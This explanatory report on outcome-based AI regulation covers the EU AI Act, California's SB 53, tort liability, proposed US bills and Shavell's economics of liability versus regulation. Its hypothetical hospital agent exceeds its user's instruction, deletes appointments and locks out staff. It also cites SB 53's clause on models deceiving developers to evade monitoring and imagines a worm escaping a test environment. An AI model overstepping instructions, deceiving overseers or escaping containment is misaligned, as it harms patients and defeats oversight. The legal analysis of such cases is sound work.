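# Regulating AI by observed harm: liability, monitoring after release, and the risk of acting too late

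## What does it mean to regulate AI by its outcomes?

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) by its outcomes means making legal consequences depend on harm that has already happened. For example, a court may order a company to pay a victim, a developer may have to report an accident to a public office, or a regulator may take a product off the market. Other AI rules apply before any harm occurs, such as when a company trains a very large model or when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, and California's 2025 law on the most advanced models contain both kinds of rules. Ordinary accident law, which is much older than either, also covers AI companies.

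In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 AI bills introduced in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which passed. They complain that the press calls all of these "AI legislation", although the bills have little in common. One way to tell such laws apart is by their trigger, which is what has to happen before the law does anything. An outcome-based trigger is a specified real-world harm or incident. An input-based trigger depends on what went into a model, such as computing power or money, and a capability-based trigger depends on tests that show what the model can do.

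### The chain from training to catastrophe

A developer makes an AI model by running a learning procedure over a large body of data on many computer chips. This process gives the model its capabilities, such as writing software or carrying out a task in many steps. The developer then releases the model to the public, or to other companies that build products on it, and someone uses one of those products. If something goes wrong, that is an incident. An incident that injures people or destroys property causes harm, and harm on a large enough scale is a catastrophe.

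Lawmakers can make any link in this chain the trigger for a rule. Most of the examples below come from the official copy of the AI Act, which includes the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 3*, and from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53.

| Link | Current example | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 operations in training | Presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties |
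| Capabilities | SB 53, thresholds that each large developer defines | The model reaches the developer's own threshold | The safeguards in the developer's published framework |
| Release | SB 53, transparency report | A new or substantially modified frontier model goes to third parties | A public report, at release or before |
| Use | AI Act, high-risk systems | The intended purpose matches a listed use | Monitoring and other duties, for listed uses from 2 December 2027 |
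| Incident | AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with a model in the top risk class | A report to the EU's AI Office |
| Harm | Damages claim under US state law | Injury through lack of reasonable care | Payment to the victim |
| Catastrophe | SB 53, harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control | A report to California's Office of Emergency Services |

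Harm can occur before a model is released. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company whose researchers ask a model for a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. European law may also apply to such a model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they keep in-house can still fall under the AI Act.

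The thresholds in the first row are based on the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations. Each operation is a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, and the European Commission estimates that a training run that large costs tens of millions of euros. A lower threshold of 10^23 helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to *Neu*, from the German outlet Digital Magazin. California's threshold is 10^26, which includes the original training run and any later training by the developer.

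California's compute threshold is ten times the European one, and some models fall between the two. Digital Magazin cites an estimate by Austria's regulator that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3 405B, which is well above the European threshold and well below California's. California also limits its heavier duties to developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

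The amendments of July 2026 left the EU's compute threshold unchanged. The Commission has the power to change it, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. There is a separate dispute about whether compute is a good guide to danger at all.

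The AI Act uses compute as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that passes 10^25 operations is only presumed to have them. Under the same article, the Commission can also decide to put a model in the top risk class because of its capabilities or impact. California's statute leaves capability thresholds to the companies. Each large developer must define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, publish them in a safety framework and comply with that framework.

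"Incident" is the slipperiest word in the chain. In everyday speech an incident can pass without anybody getting hurt, but a "serious incident" under the AI Act must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
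- serious harm to property or the environment

The European duty to report incidents is thus mostly a duty to report harm. Three of the four types of "critical safety incident" in California also require actual harm. The fourth applies even without harm, when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

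### What a trigger sets off

We can infer little about how severe a rule's consequence will be from the condition that triggers it. For example, a developer that crosses the European compute threshold can continue training and selling. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, it must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. The duty to report incidents is itself triggered by outcomes, so an input-based trigger determines which developers are subject to an outcome-based one.

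Harm can lead to consequences ranging from a report, the mildest, to a shutdown. An investigation may follow the report. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order corrective measures. European law distinguishes a withdrawal, which keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from a recall, which retrieves it from organisations that already have it or disables it there. A shutdown is more severe than either. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that US lawmakers want developers to build in a way to suspend or shut down a model that presents a severe risk.

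Fines usually punish a breach of the rules, whether or not anyone was harmed. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and a developer that files no transparency report is in violation even if its model never harms anyone. Van der Merwe and colleagues separate penalties for breaking a safety rule from damages for causing an injury. Only the damages depend on the outcome, although both come after the event.

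### The legal terms

Lawyers sort all these measures by timing. Ex ante measures apply before harm, and ex post measures apply after it. Curl and Rozenshtein count licences and tests before release as ex ante, and incident reports as ex post. They put accident law in both categories, because a company pays after the injury but the prospect of paying can change what it does beforehand.

In English-speaking countries, accident law is called tort law. It is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever is responsible for the injury, even if the two had no contract and had never heard of each other. Judges made most of it, case by case. In the United States, every state has its own version, so courts in different states may treat the same AI accident differently.

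Most tort claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. Everyone owes this care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. Courts decide what was reasonable by looking at earlier cases, expert opinion and what other firms in the industry do. A company that broke a safety statute will find it hard to argue that it was careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, so a company may still lose even if it obeyed them all.

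Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this standard to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. They could conceivably add AI development to the list, though they are reluctant to lengthen it. Products liability, a related body of law, mixes strict and negligence-like standards. It may not cover AI models, because the few court decisions on the point mostly hold that software is not a "product" unless it comes inside a physical one.

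Under either standard, the injured person has to prove causation, which generally means showing that the injury, more likely than not, would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The injury must also be of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. If a third person misused the product, many courts will treat the misuse as an "intervening cause" that frees the maker from liability, unless the maker could have foreseen the misuse.

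A plaintiff who proves all this receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. A court may add punitive damages to punish or deter, usually for conduct much worse than carelessness. Few claims reach a judgment, because the parties usually settle. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that built its database from billions of internet images, settled a privacy suit for $50 million, according to Curl and Rozenshtein.

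Liability of this sort attaches a financial cost to harm, while post-deployment monitoring is used to find it. Monitoring means watching how a system behaves and how people use it after release, and recording what goes wrong. The AI Act calls this "post-market monitoring", a term that covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience with its system in order to spot any need for immediate correction. Providers of high-risk systems must do this, and according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the changes of July 2026 left that duty in place. Under Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of general-purpose models in the top risk class have a parallel duty to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay, though neither duty provides compensation for victims.

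### One case, link by link

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in California and the EU. A software firm uses the model to build an agent, a program that acts on other computer systems by itself, and sells it to hospitals to manage their appointments. On a Friday night in September 2026, a clerk at one hospital tells the agent to clear out duplicate bookings. It deletes three weeks of appointments, then locks the accounts of staff who keep re-entering them. Technicians restore the system from a backup on Monday, but by then the hospital has postponed 400 appointments, including a heart scan. On Wednesday, the patient who missed the scan collapses and is hospitalized for nine days.

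The compute triggers took effect long before any of this. California's law covers a company that has begun a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so it applied from the first day of training. The European presumption arose when the run passed 10^25 operations, a twentieth of the way through.

A capability trigger would have taken effect during the developer's tests, if at all. California's thresholds cover catastrophic risks from models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without human supervision, or evade human control. Deleting database rows is a routine task for an agent, so tests for catastrophic capabilities would probably not flag it. The developer had to publish a transparency report that included a summary of those tests when it released the model. The software firm had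 no such duty because it had not trained a frontier model.

Whether the agent is a high-risk system in the EU depends on its intended purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, this means the use the provider has in mind, and human supervision does not change the system's class. The list of high-risk uses covers areas such as critical infrastructure and access to essential services. An agent that only finds free slots might fall outside it, while one that decides which patient goes first would be more likely to fall within it. The classification will have no practical effect in September 2026, because the duties for listed uses start in December 2027.

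On Friday night, then, the incident happens, and probably no AI-specific reporting duty applies yet. Nobody has suffered an injury. The European test for infrastructure asks for a disruption that is both serious and irreversible, and a booking system that is back on Monday hardly meets the second half. (Laws on cybersecurity or patient data might demand a report of their own.)

Wednesday's events change the legal position. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains what counts as a serious incident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads serious harm to health as including a condition that requires hospital treatment. The words "directly or indirectly" could cover harm caused by a missed scan. But another law firm, Freshfields, points out that the guidance addresses only high-risk systems, so it is at most a hint of how the AI Office would read the separate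 duty on model developers. In California, the developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "loss of control" of its model that causes death or bodily injury. The statute's definitions don't include "loss of control", and lawyers could argue over whether the phrase covers an agent that went further than a clerk instructed.

Any investigation, recall or withdrawal would come after such a report, or after a regulator learned of the case some other way. Damages come last, and to get them the patient might sue the hospital, the software firm and the developer together. To prove negligence, she would have to show, for example, that a careful firm would have made the agent ask before it deleted anything, and that an earlier scan would have prevented her collapse. Under strict liability, she would still have to prove the second point but not the first. If her losses came to $300,000, that would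 be the compensatory award, and a court might add punitive damages if it found that the firm had known of the fault and hidden it. The hospital would more likely base a claim for its own lost income on its contract with the software firm. A final judgment often comes several years after a claim is filed.

An incident at one hospital would be too small to set off the catastrophe trigger. Suppose instead that the agent did the same thing at 300 hospitals in one night, and that more than 50 patients died or were seriously injured. The toll would be large enough for California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the definition also depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what the model did. The agent did not help with a weapon, and its deletion of bookings is hard to call a cyberattack when a clerk had asked for a clean-up. The most likely argument is that the agent evaded its user's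 control when it locked out the staff who were re-entering the appointments. If that argument failed, the catastrophe trigger would not apply, however many patients had died. The developer would then have to report the event only if it counted as a "loss of control", which is as doubtful here as in the case of the single patient.

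## Why wait for harm instead of regulating inputs?

In the hospital example, the duties attached to the compute thresholds mainly covered catastrophic risks, so they did little for the patient who missed her scan. A damages claim would have addressed the missed scan directly.

By autumn 2026 this view had support at the top of the US government. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is to make AI's creators liable. He and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Scholars had already made the case in more detail, with several independent arguments.

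### Compute as a measure of danger

Compute thresholds are based on the assumptions that models trained with more compute, meaning more arithmetic, are more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, challenged the link between compute and risk in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts, while Falcon has 180 billion. Meta trained its model on much more text, but still used only about a fifth of Falcon's compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each word fragment of training text.

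Hooker gave several reasons for such reversals. Developers had learned to choose better training data and to train small models on the output of larger ones. They could also improve a finished model's results, for instance by having it work through a problem in steps or giving it a search tool, which adds little or nothing to a count of training operations. In addition, no one could predict how much compute would produce a dangerous ability, because the known regularities relate compute to a model's errors in predicting text, and those errors are little guide to what a user can do with the model. She concluded that thresholds in their existing form would probably fail to reduce risk.

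Research on efficiency supports the same conclusion. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates the improvement at around 400% a year. Even a fourfold gain each year would produce the same tenfold reduction in about 20 months.

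Starting in 2024, developers made reasoning models by training language models further, through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This moves part of the computing from training to inference, when the model answers users, and neither the European nor the Californian threshold counts computing done at that stage. Ball notes that many earlier thresholds would have missed reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. One was R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. By the same rule of thumb, its base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. Later that year the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so training compute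 did not correctly rank even two successive models from one company by capability.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defended thresholds as a first filter. A threshold identifies models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations then help determine which safeguards those models need. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it still broadly tracks capability. Evaluations give better evidence of danger, but developers can't run them until there is a model to test.

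Their defence works well for harmless models above the threshold, since the result is some unnecessary paperwork and testing, but less well for dangerous models below it, which never undergo the tests. The European Commission can classify such a model itself, but only if it notices the model.

Even if Hooker is right about compute, it doesn't follow that the law should wait for harm. She proposed thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, because models change almost weekly. Private bodies would certify developers that volunteered, and certification would reduce those developers' liability by protecting them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

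The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill, comes closer to a threshold based on results. Its expert group compared thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model and its downstream impact. The group found compute the most attractive of the cost measures, though best combined with other measures, and considered observed downstream impact promising but difficult to use in practice. Impact here can mean reach, such as the number of commercial users, so a model with a large impact may have harmed nobody. The group wanted policymakers to use predictions and simulations as well as observed harm, so the report gives little support for waiting until harm occurs.

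### What developers know

A regulator who writes a safety rule has to estimate how large the risk is, how much the rule would reduce it, and what the rule would cost in compliance and lost innovation. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that agencies are badly placed to do this because the labs understand their own models better. Some rules will be too strict and others too lax. But a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to make these estimates itself and to take any precaution worth its cost. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who are more sceptical of liability, also expect a large information gap between regulators and companies. The economist Steven Shavell made such a gap one of his conditions for preferring liability to regulation.

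But Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence liability could discourage companies from investigating risks, because a developer that documents a danger creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use against it. Legislators could respond by replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks, or by requiring companies to investigate. A duty to investigate would be an ex ante rule, so a negligence system may need some regulation to keep developers informed about risks.

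### Risks that nobody listed

The hospital's booking agent was hard to fit into California's list of catastrophic risks. No such list is needed if developers must pay for whatever harm their systems cause. Weil adds that rules work well for making companies adopt well-established precautions but poorly for making them look for new ones. He thinks this matters a great deal for AI because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe.

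The strength of this argument depends on the legal standard. Negligence requires only reasonable care, which Weil takes to mean established safety practices, so he relies on strict liability to encourage new ones. The foreseeability requirement is another obstacle, because a court may well find a risk unforeseeable if no rule-writer foresaw it. A legislature that wanted liability to cover such risks would therefore have to change the foreseeability requirement as well as the standard of care.

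Liability would still not cover some harms. Election disinformation may damage a whole society without giving any one person a claim for a measurable loss. Weil also imagines a case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it, and OpenAI, under pressure from their progress, rushes out a system that hurts people. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable for that, so he accepts that open release may need direct regulation.

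### Rules written too early

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required training data to be relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete". Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, objected that these criteria conflict with basic statistics. A developer can find errors in data only by comparing it with the true values, which often nobody has. Accurate data also goes out of date as the world changes. They feared that a demand for perfect data would put companies off investing in AI at all. Lawmakers softened the standard during about three years of negotiation, before it bound anyone. The final Act asks for error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible".

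Kretschmer and colleagues want liability to be the key regulatory mechanism, but they would still regulate inputs. They object to working backwards from every harm an AI system might cause, and would focus regulation on data instead, particularly the data a system uses in operation. The threat of liability would force companies to know what data they had used and how to retrain a system that broke the law. Developers and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use) would share liability according to the source of the harm. For example, somebody may have manipulated the data to change the system's output, or the world may have changed since the developer collected the data. Their objection to the AI Act is therefore quite different from Hooker's, and a better rule on inputs would address much of it.

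Early rules may also favour the companies that help write them. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley complained that AI executives who warn of catastrophe also support measures that would give them a role in writing the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. About two weeks later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation, and would override certain state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found the draft reasonable but weaker than a rival bill in the House.

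Small firms also have reason to worry about thresholds. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover a much wider range of models, including those of firms that may lack the means to comply. A fixed threshold can become too broad as large training runs become common, and it can also miss efficient models that are just as capable as the ones it covers.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts may be harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, because there are many courts in different states. But they add that industry groups have long lobbied to limit tort law. Liability could also favour big companies, which can pay for lawyers and insurance more easily than start-ups can.

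### Disputed forecasts

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but lawmakers can adopt an outcome-based rule without settling the question. At the September hearing, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but he wanted companies to pay for the damage they cause regardless. Weil argues that by the time a jury considers a case, a specific system has failed in a specific way, so the jury knows more about the danger than a regulator could have known before release.

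The forecasts still matter, because developers have to make them when they decide how much to spend on safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that the company that most underestimates the danger of its models would be the keenest to release them, just as the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it at auction (the "winner's curse"). They would therefore require every company with sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk.

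Weil would instead require liability insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer is likely to be more cautious than the developer, and a developer that could neither afford cover nor raise enough capital to self-insure could not deploy its model. He admits that this is a hybrid of liability and ex ante regulation. The requirement would also need a capability-based trigger to set the amount of cover, so the problem of measuring danger in advance would remain.

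### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Weil wrote his article in reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who would probably choose administrative regulation over tort law if forced to pick one. They see liability as a stopgap until regulation exists and a useful addition afterwards. Weil would make liability the main instrument and use regulation to fill the gaps.

Weil's case starts from what economists call a negative externality, in which a developer takes risks but other people suffer the harm. The textbook remedy is to make the developer pay, either through a tax on the risky activity or through compensation for the harm. A tax suits carbon dioxide, because each tonne is easy to measure while the damage from a particular tonne is almost impossible to trace. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI. The risk added by one decision in a lab is hard to measure, but he expects the harm to be fairly concentrated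 and traceable. The comparison is good if he is right about tracing, but Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that he is, since a victim whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

A new model may benefit many people who never pay its developer, so van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could deter innovation that does more good than harm. Weil replies that grants, tax credits and prizes can reward those benefits more precisely than excusing developers from paying for accidents. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

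The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the liability of American nuclear power producers and required them to carry insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite it as an example of how legislation can reshape liability, but Weil opposes using it as a template for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that no set of rules short of a global ban on models above a certain capability would make AI safe. He wants developers or their insurers to carry the risk of the worst outcomes. But not knowing how to guarantee safety is a weak reason to reject rules that would reduce the danger, which is all his opponents expect the rules to do.

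In practice their positions overlap a good deal. Weil agrees that judges may develop the law too slowly, and wants legislatures to set clear liability rules before the first big cases. He argues that companies change their behavior because they expect to pay. He also accepts that developers may need prescriptive security rules and government help against hackers who work for foreign states. The hardest remaining problem is harm too large for any company to pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use regulation to address it, while Weil would have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

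Weil's argument gives the Trump administration little support, because he says that existing tort law fails to deter very large harms. In October 2026 he also warned, Stanciuc reports, that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a computer on its own.

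### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would change this. The table below draws on the text of the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* and, for the two newer proposals, on reports by MeriTalk and Stanciuc.

| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senators Durbin and Hawley | Senators Hawley and Murphy | Representative Trahan |
| Who is liable | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers |
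| For what | Physical, property, financial, reputational and psychological harm | Damage or loss from hacking | Harm caused by their agents |
| Standard of fault | Negligence in design or warnings; breach of an express warranty; strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect | Developers: no reasonable safeguards although they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage | Strict liability |
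| Stage reached | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Announced 1 October 2026 | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act has no compute threshold. It would classify AI systems as products and define them so broadly that ordinary recommendation software would qualify. The sponsors stress in their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that the bill prescribes no particular development steps and relies on liability to make companies careful.

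The bill's strict liability is narrower than the name suggests. A developer could be liable even if it took all possible care, but the victim would still have to prove that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. To prove a design defect, she would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill makes proof easier by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, and by counting unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the system as part of its "design". A system that broke an applicable safety regulation would count as defective with respect to the risks the regulation addressed, so even this bill would give more force to rules set in advance.

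In the hospital example, the bill would treat the software firm as a developer, because it designed the agent, and the hospital as a deployer. The hospital could ask the court to drop it from the case if it had neither modified nor misused the agent, and if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital might be liable instead.

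The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. One major AI provider's terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Companies may object more strongly that the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, as Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* reports.

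The AI Agent Accountability Act deals only with hacking, but it would add criminal penalties. In September Hawley spoke of punishing companies that design agents recklessly. But as MeriTalk describes the bill, the standard for developers is closer to negligence, because it depends on reasonable safeguards and on what a company had reason to know. Under that wording, a developer couldn't protect itself simply by not testing for hacking ability. Federal and state attorneys general could sue over attempted hacking as well as successful attacks, so part of the bill would apply before any damage occurs.

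Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act goes furthest on fault because it would make developers strictly liable. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue. According to the press release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan released it as a discussion draft, which is a step before formal introduction. Senator Marsha Blackburn's much longer Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, contains liability rules similar to those of the AI LEAD Act, according to Stone (2026) in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*.

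None of these proposals had become law by mid-October 2026, when The Straits Times reported that Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright confirmed that no federal statute yet covered liability for AI agents. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

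*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a stricter model bill. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, without requiring victims to prove a defect. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had acted unexpectedly. A catastrophe would mean at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months.

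But the model bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The institute uses compute much as Heim and Koessler recommend, to filter which developers the law covers, and then bases their liability on harm. Hooker's objection therefore applies to liability as well. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations killed a thousand people, their families could not sue under this bill and would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

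## When does economic theory favour liability over rules set in advance?

Weil and van der Merwe and colleagues argue about AI with ideas that economists first worked out for ordinary accidents. The standard comparison of liability with regulation comes from two papers by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, both of which appeared in journals in 1984 after circulating as working papers. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that should decide between them:

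- who knows more about the risk, the regulator or the people who create it
- whether those people could pay for all the harm they might do
- whether they might never face a lawsuit for it
- how much each system costs to run

The companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), puts every factor except running costs into a mathematical model. In one of its examples, a man fells a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. Liability works well here because he knows more about the tree than any agency could, he can probably pay for the garage, and nobody doubts who did it. It works less well for nuclear accidents and asbestos, because the losses can exceed everything the responsible firm owns, and a victim with lung cancer may never learn whether her workplace caused it.

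### How a frontier developer compares

A frontier developer knows its own model better than an agency does, just as the man knows his own tree better, and this favours liability. But Shavell allowed that a regulator may understand some risks better than firms do, for instance when assessing them takes specialist medical or ecological knowledge. A government may likewise know more than a lab about foreign hackers who want to steal a model, or about how well a hospital system would cope with an attack. The argument from knowledge therefore supports liability more strongly for the model's own behaviour than for what happens around it.

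Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that in earlier economic studies the developer is usually the party able to prevent harm most cheaply, and that the role of the business operating a model shrinks as the model becomes more autonomous. That is a reason to place the burden on developers, but a licence condition would do this just as well as a damages claim.

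Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the harm. The patient in the hospital example lost $300,000, which any large developer could pay. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth, and Trout concludes that liability alone would then give the developer too little reason for caution. Liability can therefore suit a company well when its agent deletes appointments but poorly when its model might help to start an epidemic.

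For many AI harms, the chance that the responsible party will escape suit also favours regulation. Shavell says this can happen when the harm is hard to trace, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. People who steal bank logins or spread disinformation can escape suit in these ways. An agent that locks staff out of a hospital's booking system is much easier to identify.

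Liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is hurt. If a precaution removed a danger completely, courts would never hear a case about it, while a regulator would still have to inspect. In a later paper, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell adds that courts should therefore examine conduct in more detail than regulators do, since they examine it much less often. The saving matters a great deal when there are millions of motorists to inspect, but less for frontier AI, where there are only a few developers and the possible losses are enormous.

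### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

The problem of limited assets has a simple mathematical form. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm if one happens. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society wants the lowest possible total of spending on care and expected harm:

x + p(x)h

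The total is lowest when the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, −p′(x)h = 1, where p′(x) is the change in probability from an extra dollar of care.

Under strict liability, a firm that can pay for everything faces the same total and chooses the same level of care. But a firm with assets w, smaller than h, can lose only w. It minimises a different total:

x + p(x)w

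This firm stops spending when −p′(x)w = 1, which happens at a lower level of care. If its assets would cover a twentieth of the harm, it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent $20 of expected harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, even if it is large and profitable, because the term depends only on how its assets compare with the harm it could do.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 billion on precautions to cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The spending would be well worth it for society, because expected harm would fall by $5 billion, from $10 billion to $5 billion.

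A developer with $50 billion in assets gains much less from the extra care. Its expected loss falls from 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, to $0.25 billion. It would be spending $2 billion to save $0.25 billion, so it declines. Halving the risk is worthwhile for the developer only if 0.5% of its assets exceeds $2 billion, which means assets above $400 billion.

The chance that the firm won't be sued makes this worse. Shavell multiplies the firm's expected payment by q, the probability that somebody sues after the harm. If q is 50%, the developer in the example needs assets above $800 billion. If q is below 40%, it declines even with assets of $1 trillion. A court could correct for missed lawsuits by awarding more than the victim's loss, but larger awards have no effect on a firm that has already run out of money.

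Weil prefers strict liability, but negligence can give a firm that can't pay in full a stronger incentive to take a known precaution. Suppose the court would treat the $2 billion as reasonable care. A developer that spends it then owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so the spending removes the whole 1% risk of losing everything, where under strict liability it removes only half. The asset threshold above which the precaution is worth the money falls to $200 billion. The developer with $50 billion would decline to spend the money under either rule.

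None of this applies when the developer can afford to pay for the harm. If the accident would cost $20 billion, halving a 1% risk saves both the developer and society an expected $100 million, so liability gives the developer the right incentive.

The model also assumes that firms estimate the odds of harm correctly and care only about expected cost. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists reasons to doubt this in frontier AI, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout. These could lead even a very rich developer to take too little care. Developers do have some reason to be careful, since customers may abandon a product that hurts them. But Trout expects this to matter mostly for small risks and accidents involving the product's own users, so it does little to protect strangers in a catastrophe.

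### The value of waiting

In Shavell's model, a firm makes one decision and never learns anything new. But people learn about the dangers of a new technology over time, and it is sometimes better to wait for that information.

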